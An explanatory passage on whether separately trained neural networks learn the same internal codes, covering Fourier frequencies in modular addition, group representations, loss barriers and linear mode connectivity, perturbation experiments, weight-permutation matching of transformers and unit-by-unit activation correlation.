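Each frequency alone ranks the right answer first, but some wrong answers come close. These close wrong answers differ between frequencies, so using more frequencies widens the right answer's lead. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit for addition modulo 23 with 128 units whose weights they set by hand. The average loss (the error that training minimises) was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four and about 10^−14 with all 11.

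The task gives no reason to prefer one frequency to another. Renaming every number a as 2a modulo 7 keeps every sum correct: 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 6 + 3 = 2. But a wave of frequency 1 in the new numbers is a wave of frequency 2 in the old ones. When the modulus is prime, a renaming of this kind can turn any frequency into any other.

The choice of frequency still affects the code. At frequency 1, the nearest neighbours of 0 on the circle are 1 and 6, while at frequency 2 they are 3 and 4. Two networks that use different frequencies therefore have different relational structures, and renumbering the units cannot make them match.

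### One squaring unit modulo 7

Take a hidden unit that squares its total input instead of applying a ReLU. Suppose that its weight for the first number is cos(2πka/7 + φ₁) and its weight for the second is cos(2πkb/7 + φ₂). The phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves sideways. If A and B stand for the two angles, the unit's activation is

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B)

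Only the last term depends on a + b:

cos(A + B) = cos(2πk(a + b)/7 + φ₁ + φ₂)

Now let the unit's outgoing weight to answer c be cos(2πkc/7 + ψ). Multiplying the two waves gives

½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7 + φ₁ + φ₂ − ψ)

plus a wave in a + b + c. The term shown is the score from the table above, shifted by φ₁ + φ₂ − ψ. It peaks exactly at the right answer only if

ψ = φ₁ + φ₂

up to full turns. Input phases of 40 and 70 degrees require an output phase of 110 degrees, and input phases of 200 and 300 degrees require 140. If ψ falls short by a seventh of a turn at frequency 1, the peak moves to a + b + 1, and the unit supports an answer that is always one too high. If ψ is off by half a turn, the right answer gets the lowest score.

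A unit can thus have any frequency and any two input phases, but these determine its output phase. This is the clearest case of an arbitrary choice constraining the rest. However, the equation doesn't show which part came first, and neither does the fit between two layers of a trained network.

Each unit's output contains unwanted terms, but these depend on the phases differently from the wanted term, so they tend to cancel when many units share a frequency but have different phases. If both numbers pass through the same input weights, so that φ₁ = φ₂, two false peaks remain at c = 2a and c = 2b, each half as high as the true one. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the true peak is at 1 and the false ones are at 6 and 3.

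### Generalised frequencies

In a second paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, published in June, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that a simplified form of training produces units of this kind. The paper covers every finite group, of which modular addition is one example. A group is a set with a rule for combining two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, one element must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, where combining two reorderings means performing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order in which they are combined can change the result.

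A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. It is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller representations. In addition modulo p, an irreducible representation assigns each element a a single complex number at the angle 2πka/p, so each one corresponds to a frequency k. In groups where the order of combination matters, some irreducible representations need larger matrices, and a network has to learn several numbers together to use one.

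The network in the June paper has two layers of weights, with units that square their input, and it trains on every possible pair of elements. Each unit has one weight vector for the first element, one for the second and one for the output, all starting in random directions. In the first stage of training, the vectors turn but keep their lengths, and the network's outputs stay small. In the second stage, the directions are frozen and only the scale of each unit changes.

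While the outputs are small, the loss is approximately a sum of separate terms, one for each unit. For modular addition, lowering a unit's term amounts to raising

E = Σ_k α_k β_k γ_k cos(φ₁,k + φ₂,k − ψ_k)

where α_k, β_k and γ_k are the magnitudes of frequency k in the unit's three weight vectors. The cosine is largest when the phases obey the rule derived above. The product of magnitudes favours a single frequency. If the squared magnitudes in each vector add up to 1, putting everything into one frequency gives E = 1, while dividing it equally between two gives only 2 × (1/√2)³ = 0.71.

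He and colleagues proved that each unit almost surely ends with a single irreducible representation and its mirror image. Mixed solutions exist, but the ones where training could settle are unstable, and a random start has probability zero of leading to them. When the representation consists of larger matrices, the unit's three learned matrices all have rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. Each is also proportional to a product of the other two, which generalises the phase rule. In an experiment on a group of 21 elements, each of the 20 units shown concentrated on one representation.

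### How an early lead grows

The February paper contains equations for how one frequency develops inside one unit. They assume that both numbers pass through the same input weights. If α and β are the input and output magnitudes, and D = 2φ − ψ is the error in the phases, then early in training

dα/dt ≈ 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p α² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p (4β − α²/β) sin D

Each frequency grows independently of the others, and larger ones grow faster. Once a frequency's phases agree and its two magnitudes grow in proportion, its growth rate is proportional to the square of its size. If one frequency starts at 1 and another at 0.9, the second has reached only about 8 when the first reaches 100, and the ratio between them has grown from about 1.1 to about 12.

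In the June paper, the weight vectors have fixed length, so the other frequencies shrink as the dominant one grows. For commutative groups (those in which order doesn't matter), He and colleagues proved that if all phases agree at the start, the frequency with the largest starting magnitude comes to dominate, and its lead over the others grows exponentially. A theorem in the February paper instead assumes equal starting magnitudes, and in that case the frequency whose phases are closest to agreement dominates with high probability. Neither theorem covers an ordinary random start, in which both magnitudes and phases vary, but in the February experiments the dominant frequency typically began with a relatively large magnitude and a small phase error.

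These results give some mathematical support, at least within a single unit, to the claim that early choices constrain later ones. A small accidental advantage at the start lets one frequency suppress the others. The input and output phases both change until they align, so it is less accurate to say that the input phases settle first and force the output phase. They align early, while the magnitudes are still of the same order as at the start, and then stop changing.

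The results are not evidence that units constrain one another. This approximation splits the loss into a separate term for each unit, so no unit influences another. If unit 1 settles on frequency 3, for example, that does not affect which frequency unit 2 settles on.

For commutative groups without self-mirrored frequencies, such as addition with any odd modulus, each unit is equally likely to end up with any frequency, and its phase is uniformly distributed and independent of its frequency. This is because the random start favours no frequency. In a network of 1,024 units trained on a version of addition modulo 15, each frequency ended up with a nearly equal share of the units.

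The analysis relies on considerable simplifications. The network has only two layers, is trained on all the data, and uses a squaring function that He and colleagues found often makes ordinary training unstable. The analysis also treats training as continuous motion instead of separate steps, and assumes small outputs, an approximation that is reliable only for a limited time.

The February experiments relax several of these conditions. With 512 ReLU units, a standard training method and addition modulo 23, every unit still settled on one frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase. After training, replacing the ReLU with squaring left accuracy at 100 per cent, whereas replacing it with cubing reduced accuracy to 3.6 per cent, about chance level. The trained network therefore seems to rely mainly on the squaring part of the ReLU's behaviour.

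In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a network on only three quarters of the pairs and applied strong weight decay, which continually pulls weights towards zero. The network first memorised its training pairs, using units in which one frequency was already the strongest but others were still present. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies and left the strongest one in place, and the network began to give correct answers for the pairs left out of training. There is still no proof for training on part of the data.

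### All the frequencies or only a few

With 512 units and 11 frequencies, the uniform spread gives each frequency about 47 units, and the chance that any frequency is missing is negligible. Two wide networks therefore have almost the same population of units and differ mainly in how those units are numbered, which is awkward for the thesis. If all frequencies are equally strong, every pair of different numbers is also equally similar, as the last column of the table shows, so even the relational structure is the same in every run.

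Chance matters more in narrow networks. If 11 units each drew one of the 11 frequencies at random, about four frequencies would be missing on average, and the missing ones would vary between runs. The thesis is most informative for networks that keep only a few of the possible frequencies.

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found this in an earlier experiment, described in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*. Their networks encoded each number as an embedding of 128 entries and passed the two embeddings through two hidden layers of 100 units. Addition modulo 59 has 29 possible frequencies, and the random starting embeddings contained all of them at roughly similar strength. After training with strong weight decay, only three to five remained.

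To find out which frequencies survive, Ding and colleagues measured each one's signal, the squared length of its component in the embeddings. They took 10 sets of starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the data. A frequency's initial signal had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of runs in which it survived.

To test whether the correlation was causal, they enlarged or shrank one frequency in the starting embeddings and left the rest alone. That frequency survived in nearly every run when they made it much stronger than the average, and rarely when they made it much weaker. In a further test, they gave two frequencies a substantial signal and the rest almost none. The stronger of the two always survived, but sometimes one of the near-absent frequencies grew during training and survived in place of the weaker one.

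Frequencies that grew faster, or shrank less, in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier using the initial signal and this early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8 per cent accuracy. However, with three to five survivors out of 29 frequencies, always predicting extinction would be right 83 to 90 per cent of the time. The classifier's accuracy therefore means little unless the two classes were of similar size.

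The finding that a frequency's survival is probabilistic may be compatible with the theorem that the largest component always wins. The theorem takes all of a unit's starting weights as given, whereas Ding and colleagues held only the embeddings fixed, so the other random choices could still affect which frequency survives. A tiny disturbance could also decide between two frequencies that start at nearly the same size.

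More frequencies survived as Ding and colleagues increased the embedding from 16 entries to 128, and more survived with a larger modulus. When the researchers removed all but one frequency, the network could not do the task. With two it still made substantial errors, and with three the loss was close to zero. Linear equations in which each frequency's growth depends on the strengths of a few others described training well. In these equations, some pairs of frequencies help each other and other pairs hinder each other. The good fit is evidence that frequencies influence one another, which the small-output theory leaves out, but it doesn't establish causation.

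### When the candidates are not equal

When a network learns addition modulo a prime, all frequencies are equally good. Other groups have irreducible representations of different sizes, so the task itself could favour some of them. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks from different seeds on the 120 reorderings of five objects. The two representations that appeared most often were the sign representation, a single number that records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation, which uses four-by-four matrices. Two representations that use five-by-five matrices appeared less often, and the one that uses six-by-six matrices never appeared.

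Most of the networks used two representations, but some used more. In the network studied most closely, 7 of the 128 hidden units carried the sign representation, 119 carried the standard one, and 2 were always silent. The networks consistently learned the sign representation first. In this network, it appeared around step 250, while the standard representation took about 50,000 steps.

So the outcome is random but the odds are unequal, and simplicity only partly explains them. A second representation with four rows performs better than the standard one for the same total size of weights, but the networks learned it less often.

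He and colleagues found the opposite tendency. On the 24 reorderings of four objects, representations with larger matrices took over more units than those with smaller ones, even though small ones can reach a higher value of the quantity that training increases. Their explanation is that a random weight vector has more of its length in a large representation, because a large representation has more entries. The two experiments are hard to compare because Chughtai and colleagues used ReLU units and weight decay and counted the representations in each network, while He and colleagues used squaring units and counted how many units each representation had. The odds must depend at least partly on the training method and the distribution of starting weights, and not only on the group.

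### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also differ in how they use a frequency. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two procedures for addition modulo 59 that both place the numbers on circles. The "clock" procedure adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points. Its score for answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/59.

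The "pizza" procedure takes the midpoint between the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The resulting score has an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor is close to zero when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the procedure cannot distinguish these pairs.

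Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one that gave both numbers constant attention. In the constant-attention network, small changes to either input affected the scores almost identically, with a similarity of 99 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the ordinary network. The score of the right answer also depended strongly on a − b in the constant-attention network but much less in the ordinary one. They concluded that the constant-attention network used the pizza procedure and the ordinary one used the clock procedure.

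The difference between pizza and clock networks came more from their design than from chance, so although it is often cited as evidence against universality, it is weak evidence about the effect of random seeds. When Zhong and colleagues gradually mixed constant attention with learned attention, the networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp boundary, whose position depended on the network's width.

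Later work also found a smaller difference between the two kinds of network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares individual units in both. A unit of frequency 15 modulo 59 responds to numbers about 59/15, or 3.9, apart, so if it is active at a, it is also active at a ± 4. Both kinds of network combine groups of such units in the same way. After the researchers renumbered the inputs to account for the frequency, the pizza units looked almost identical to a simple sum of two waves.

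*On the geometry and topology of representations* starts from that sum of waves, cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), which is the total input of the squaring unit modulo 7. The inputs to the units of a given frequency trace out a flat disc if φ₁ = φ₂ in every unit, and a torus (the surface of a ring), which needs four dimensions here, if the two phases are independent. Across 703 trained models, both of Zhong and colleagues' designs produced nearly equal phases and therefore the disc. A published "clock" network from the original study also had the disc, while networks with separate input weights for the two numbers produced the torus. The design therefore determines whether a unit has one free input phase or two, and the seed determines the value of each free phase.

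In the original study, Zhong and colleagues found that each of a pizza network's three main circles had a companion at twice its frequency. Doubling the frequency turns half a circle into a full one, so numbers opposite each other on the main circle lie together on its companion. The companion therefore works best where the main circle fails. The main circles alone reached 99.7 per cent accuracy, and the companions alone only 16.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the main frequencies are set by chance, that training then forms the companions to correct the main circles' errors, and that weight decay later makes the companions unimportant. If so, the chance choice of main frequencies determines which other frequencies the network learns next. The researchers inferred this order from finished networks rather than observing it during training.

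### Why training finds waves at all

Chance can select among frequencies only because training produces waves, and the structure of the task explains much of why it does. The complete table of sums stays correct if one adds 1 to every a and every answer. Waves are the patterns for which this shift changes only the phase, so frequencies can develop separately in the equations above.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier analyses presuppose part of what they should explain, because they write the weights as waves from the start. It begins with the statistics of the training examples, identifies which statistics enter the largest terms of the early weight changes, and derives the dominant waves from those. On this account, the data determine which codes are possible, and the random initial weights only select among them.

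The strongest counterevidence comes from Zhong and colleagues. Only 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers that solved the task, and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones, had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. In some that failed, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. But the test checks whether each of the four principal components (the directions in which the embeddings vary most) is a single wave, so a component that mixes two frequencies fails. Ding and colleagues found that principal components match the underlying circles only loosely. Some of the networks that failed may therefore use waves that the test could not separate. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these networks to future work.

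## Experiments that disturb training at chosen moments

Nobody can yet solve the equations of training for a network that recognises photographs or writes text, so researchers use experiments to find out when the outcome of training becomes hard to change. They copy the network partway through training, change something in one copy, finish training both, and compare them. If the copies end up alike, the outcome no longer depended on the change; otherwise, chance could still affect it at that point.

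### The loss barrier

Comparing the copies weight by weight is of little use, because networks with very different weights can behave identically. Most of these experiments instead test whether a mixture of the two networks still works. For weights θ_A and θ_B, the mixture is

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from network A to network B. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along this line, measured from the average loss of the two ends:

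barrier = max L(θ(λ)) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

If the barrier is close to zero, every mixture works about as well as the originals. Researchers then call the networks linearly connected and say they lie in the same basin.

Suppose network A computes the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its two units have incoming weights of 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. Network B is the same network with the two units swapped. Averaging the weights of A and B makes both incoming weights zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. On the inputs 1 and −1, the mean squared error is 0 for A and B but 1 for the averaged network, so the loss barrier between A and B is 1. Swapping B's units back removes the barrier.

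A barrier can therefore come from the numbering of the units alone. The absence of a barrier also doesn't prove that units with the same number do the same job. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening two separately trained networks steadily improves their mixture, until it matches the originals without any reordering. Unit 12 in one run still has no particular reason to detect what unit 12 detects in another, so at large widths the test can miss differences between codes.

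### Copies trained on different data orders

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained image classifiers for k steps and then made two copies of each. Both copies finished training on the same images, but in different orders and with different random alterations. Frankle and colleagues counted the copies as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the straight line between their weights.

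When they made the copies before the first training step, only the smallest network, which recognised handwritten digits, produced connected copies. In the larger networks, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. So the starting weights alone do not determine the outcome, which also depends on the random order of the training data.

Copies that separated somewhat later did become connected. For two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the copies had to share the first 3 per cent of training (ResNet-20) or the first 1.5 per cent (VGG-16). On the much larger ImageNet collection, they had to share the first 20 per cent for ResNet-50 and the first 16 per cent for Inception-v3.

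The effect of copying the network later must come from the state it had reached, not from the copies having less time left to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by giving every pair of copies a full-length training run, with the learning rate (the size of the training steps) reset to its initial schedule, and the results did not change.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* that the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data) determined the final basin in their networks. The neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the outputs for another, changed rapidly in the same few epochs and at a steady rate afterwards. When they froze the kernel at a point between 15 and 45 per cent of the way through training and continued with a linear approximation,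 the result was as good as full training.

Much of what the network needs is therefore in place early, although the kernel keeps changing and the code may change with it. Fort and colleagues also counted how often a ReLU unit was on in one copy and off in the other for the same image. This count is closer than the barrier to a test of whether a concept has moved, because copies of one network start with their units numbered the same way. Their measures changed together during training.

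### Changing a single weight

Different data keep pushing the copies apart until the end of training, so these experiments cannot isolate the effect of one moment. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed that difficulty:

1. They trained a network up to a chosen step t.
2. They made two copies and added a small disturbance to the weights of one.
3. They finished training both copies on the same examples, in the same order, with the same random alterations and deterministic arithmetic.
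4. They compared the two finished networks.

Without a disturbance, the copies ended up identical, so any difference between them must come from the disturbance at step t. As the disturbance, Kwok and colleagues used either random noise or the change that one extra training step would make. They expressed its size as a percentage of the size of the starting weights.

Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps and found that a disturbance of 0.01 per cent at the start produced a large barrier. They then disturbed fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing one weight in about a million was enough. This change is well below the noise from ordinary hardware, so repeating a run with the same seed may not reproduce the same network unless the arithmetic is also deterministic.

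The sensitivity faded quickly. The same disturbances caused much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them about 125 steps, or 0.5 per cent of the way, into training. Halfway through training, only a disturbance of about 10 per cent still produced a barrier. Both kinds of disturbance led to high barriers at the start, but later the effect depended on the direction of the change. Although the paper's title refers to chaos theory, the gap between the copies did not grow exponentially the way it would in a simple chaotic system.

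This is good evidence that the start of training is arbitrary, at least for the weights. A tiny change to one weight contains no information about what the photographs show, yet it can decide which basin the network reaches. The network becomes less sensitive to such changes as training continues, which supports the view that later training is more constrained, again at least for the weights.

How sensitive training is to disturbances depends on the network and the training settings. Training was more stable with a wider network of 8 layers instead of 20, and with a learning rate that rose over the first 20 per cent of training instead of the first 2 per cent. Combining the two changes helped further, but disturbances at the start of training still produced barriers. Adam, a common alternative to the standard training method, made training less stable. The effects of batch size and weight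 decay are unclear, because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other.

The copies can have different weights without having different codes. Kwok and colleagues therefore also compared activations in the last block of layers using angular CKA. This measure compares the two networks' relational structure and is unaffected by reordering or rotating the units, so renumbering cannot explain the differences they found. Earlier and larger disturbances led to less similar codes, and copies with higher barriers also had less similar codes.

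The differences also affected behaviour. When Kwok and colleagues averaged the outputs of the two ResNets, the combination was more accurate if their codes were less alike, which suggests that the copies made different mistakes. But angular CKA compares whole layers, and Theiss and colleagues showed that units with no effect on the output can change a layer's similarities. A difference in angular CKA therefore doesn't establish that the two copies represent "cat" with different groups of units. To show that, one would have to find the cat direction in both copies and compare the units that contribute to it.

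### Disturbing a pre-trained network

Developers often fine-tune a network, which means training it further on a new task after it has learned another. If early training constrains what happens later, pre-trained networks should be harder to divert, and in small image models they were. Kwok and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from a late stage of pre-training, disturbances of up to 1 per cent produced barriers of 0.00, even at the beginning of fine-tuning.

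The same experiment shows that the distance between two copies' weights is a poor guide to whether they are in the same basin. The straight-line distance was about 39 after a disturbance of 0.001 per cent and about 40 after one of 1 per cent. The barrier was zero both times, so the copies had moved well apart but were still in the same basin.

More pre-training sometimes made the outcome less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the text-reading model BERT that had 20,000, 200,000 or 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. Later versions of the text-generating model OLMo-1B also had higher barriers when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. An image transformer with an extra round of earlier training had barriers about ten times as high as the same model without it.

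Kwok and colleagues speculate that very long pre-training overfits a model to its original data and makes it brittle. Even if that explanation is wrong, the results show that longer training does not always make a network harder to divert. But they concern how the network learns a new task, so the same units could still carry the original concepts.

A shared starting point can also affect what one model learns from another. In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as naming the owl as its favourite animal, and had it generate sequences of numbers unrelated to the trait. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the trait if both came from the same base model, but generally not otherwise. This is evidence that models from the same base share something in how their weights produce behaviour that models from different bases don't,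 although it doesn't identify which units carry the trait.

### Matching the units of separate runs

Two networks that start from different random weights almost always have a high barrier between them. In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this barrier results from the numbering of the units, and that for most networks produced by ordinary training, some reordering of the units would remove it. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes weaker and stronger versions of this claim. In a weak version, every pair of networks may need its own reordering. Stronger versions require reorderings that work for many pairs at once, which would give all the runs something like a common numbering.

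*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) tested three ways of finding a reordering. Activation matching pairs units that respond alike to the same inputs. Weight matching pairs units with similar weights and needs no data. Because reordering one layer changes which weights line up in the next, weight matching goes through the layers repeatedly until no swap improves the match. The third method searches directly for a reordering that lowers the loss of the mixture, which takes far more computation.

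Ainsworth and colleagues used these methods to find reorderings that removed the barrier between two ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they reduced the barrier substantially but did not eliminate it, and they suspect that wider networks would do better.

The result supports universality, because it suggests that separate runs may differ in little more than the order of their units. The result also depends on training. In simple networks, matching worked poorly at first and improved during training, so the runs appear to have become more alike. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed good solutions that no reordering could connect, so the architecture allows such solutions, but ordinary training evidently doesn't produce them.

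### Matching transformers

Reordering removes less of the barrier between transformers, as expected given that their residual streams can differ by a rotation. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), Theus, Cabodi and colleagues combined a rotation of the stream with reorderings of the feed-forward units and attention heads. They started from weight matching, then adjusted the alignment to lower the loss of the mixture.

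Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this approach in two ways. They adjusted both networks instead of only one, and they used a further symmetry inside attention heads. Heads multiply pairs of weight matrices with no activation function in between, so they allow the same invertible mixing as linear networks. The table gives the barriers for separately trained models:

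| Models | Source | As trained | After weight matching | After learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformers, CIFAR-10 | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Image transformers, CIFAR-100 | Theus and colleagues | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 language models | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Large image transformers, ImageNet | Li and Shen | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
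| Pythia-160M language models | Li and Shen | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B language models | Li and Shen | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

For a language model, a barrier of 6.28 means that the mixture typically gives the correct next token a probability more than 500 times lower than the originals do. With a barrier of 0.18, the probability is about 16 per cent lower.

Theus and colleagues also tried an alignment that used only reorderings, even in the residual stream. It reduced the barrier to 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and to 1.58 for the GPT-2 models. For GPT-2, reordering removed about 64 per cent of the barrier, while the full alignment removed about 91 per cent. In terms of the four senses of "the same code", much of the difference between these runs disappears if we allow rotations, but not if we require the same units.

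The rotations look arbitrary. A rotation in many dimensions turns different planes by different angles, and Theus and colleagues found that the angles in the rotation that weight matching produced were spread almost evenly over the full circle. This fits the claim of open assignment, since nothing seems to draw the residual streams of two runs towards the same axes.

### What remains after matching

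The 91 per cent figure applies to the barrier, so it does not measure how much of the difference between the GPT-2 codes was relabelling. The barrier measures how badly a mixture performs, and a small misalignment can ruin a mixture. The search also chose alignments that made the mixture work, and a rotation of a 512-dimensional stream has 130,816 free angles, so it might find a good mixture without finding the true counterpart of each concept. Theus and colleagues' analysis makes this less likely, because learning left the reorderings essentially unchanged and adjusted the rotation only slightly.

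In several cases, a barrier remains even after alignment. It was 0.41 for the small GPT-2 models and 0.66 for the large image transformers. Li and Shen found low barriers for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, but a much higher one for the similarly sized OLMo-7B. They suggest that the training data, starting weights or details of training could be responsible. The remaining barrier might exist because one run has concepts that the other lacks, or because the search failed to find a better alignment.

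The second possibility affects how to read *The Butterfly Effect*. Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching to their diverged copies and found that it did not lower the barriers at all. They concluded that the copies probably differed in function and not only in the order of their units, but acknowledged that a better method might find a reordering that lowered the barriers. Li and Shen's results strengthen this caveat, because weight matching removed almost none of the barrier for Pythia-160M, while another alignment removed 97 per cent of it.

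The comparison has limits, because much of the improvement in Pythia came from continuous transformations that ReLU units do not allow. Entezari and colleagues' conjecture also applies only to sufficiently wide networks, and a small ResNet may not be wide enough. Kwok and colleagues' measurements of angular CKA are better evidence for a real difference than the failure of weight matching, because they don't depend on finding the right reordering of units.

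### Giving each unit an identity in advance

If the architecture doesn't determine which unit carries which concept, it should be possible to design one that does. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) studied layers in which some weights are held constant, at the same values in every run. They write that in an ordinary layer, the starting weights determine which unit carries which feature. The constants can favor one assignment over the others.

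One of their examples has two signals and four inputs. Input 1 carries the first signal and input 2 a faint copy of it, while input 3 carries the second signal and input 4 a faint copy. Unit 1 receives only inputs 1 and 4, and unit 2 only inputs 2 and 3. If the copies are a tenth as strong, unit 1 can pick up the first signal with a weight of 1 but needs a weight of 10 for the second. Weight decay penalises squared weights, so swapping the signals between the units makes the penalty 100 times as large. Training will therefore tend to give the first signal to unit 1 in every run.

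Hiding some inputs is often not enough, because real inputs are correlated and a unit can usually reconstruct the hidden ones from the rest with little difficulty. Large random constants work better, because they give each unit a different starting function that is hard to undo. But Bürgin and colleagues proved that if the constants dominate, the trainable weights can change each unit only slightly, and the network cannot approximate some functions well.

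This is another kind of evidence for open assignment. The data do not provide an asymmetry that would make the same unit carry the same feature in every run, so engineers have to add one. However, Bürgin and colleagues also assume that separate runs often learn essentially the same features and differ mainly in their order, as a defender of universality would expect.

### Features learned first

Disturbance experiments show when a basin becomes fixed, but not how the order of learning affects the code. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) controlled that order directly in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a small network with 32 binary inputs to report two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained network reported both perfectly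 on new data.

They then calculated how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. Suppose the layer has two units with activations (3e, h), where e and h are the easy and hard features, each equal to 1 or −1. The variance is 9 for the first unit and 1 for the second, so the easy feature explains 90 per cent of the total variance. The next layer can still recover both features exactly, using weights of 1/3 and 1.

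Similarly, in the trained networks, the easy feature explained far more of the variation than the hard one, although the networks output both equally accurately. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, especially while they were learning the hard feature. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature, so a researcher looking at it could have missed the hard feature.

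The easy feature was also learned first, so Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first to separate the effects of difficulty and learning order. This narrowed the gap between the features but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap arose because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. When the researchers counted all the patterns of the four relevant inputs, not only whether their sum was odd, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in networks that had learned both features at once.

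Features present in only 10 per cent of the examples also explained less variation than equally difficult features present in half of them. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in image networks and transformers, although some combinations of architecture, task and training method weakened or reversed them.

These experiments show that the history of a run can have a lasting effect on how strongly the network represents a feature, even when the final behaviour is the same. This is separate from which units carry the feature. Easy features tend to be learned first in every run, so this dependence on history can make the codes of separate runs more alike.

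## Matching units between finished networks

Loss barriers give only indirect evidence about whether two networks have the same units. Researchers test this more directly, without changing the weights, by running the same inputs through both finished networks, recording every unit's activations, and looking for units that respond alike. If many units have no counterpart, the runs differ in more than how their units are numbered.

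### Pairing units by their activations

The usual measure of likeness is the correlation between two units' activations over all the test inputs. It is 1 when the activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Rescaling a unit doesn't affect its correlations, which suits ReLU networks. Suppose that three units in one network have these correlations with three units in another:

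| | Unit 1′ | Unit 2′ | Unit 3′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Unit 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unit 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Pairing each unit with its best partner assigns 1′ to both unit 1 and unit 2, and the average correlation is 0.8. One-to-one matching uses each partner only once and maximises the total correlation. Unit 2 is then paired with 3′, with which it correlates only weakly, and the average falls to 0.63. A third method matches groups of units, so that units 1 and 2 together count as the counterpart of 1′.

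A high correlation doesn't prove that a unit has a counterpart. In the example of cat, dog and car, no unit in the rotated network C is a copy of a unit in A, yet the first units of the two networks have a correlation of 0.99. Three inputs are too few to tell these units apart. Using more inputs makes such coincidences rarer, but units can also correlate because they all respond to something general, such as the contrast of a photograph. Having more candidate units also raises the highest correlation one can expect to find.

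As a baseline, researchers rotate one network's layer at random and repeat the matching. The rotation changes only the axes, so if the original units match better than the rotated ones, the two runs must share something in the unit axes themselves.

### Some units recur and others do not

In the founding study, carried out in 2015, Li and colleagues compared units in the same layer across the four image classifiers with nearly equal scores, using ImageNet's validation images. These classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a unit means one pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image.

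In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations close to 1, and the image patches that activated them most strongly looked nearly the same. The worst pairs had correlations of about 0.3. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17 per cent in the first layer, 37 in the second, 63 in the third, 92 in the fourth and 75 in the fifth. Li and colleagues also tried mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same, so the result doesn't depend much on using correlation.

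One-to-one matching often paired a unit with a far worse match than its best match in the other network. Li and colleagues suggest this may happen because the networks use different numbers of units for the same subspace. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one unit will be left over even though both networks represent faces equally well.

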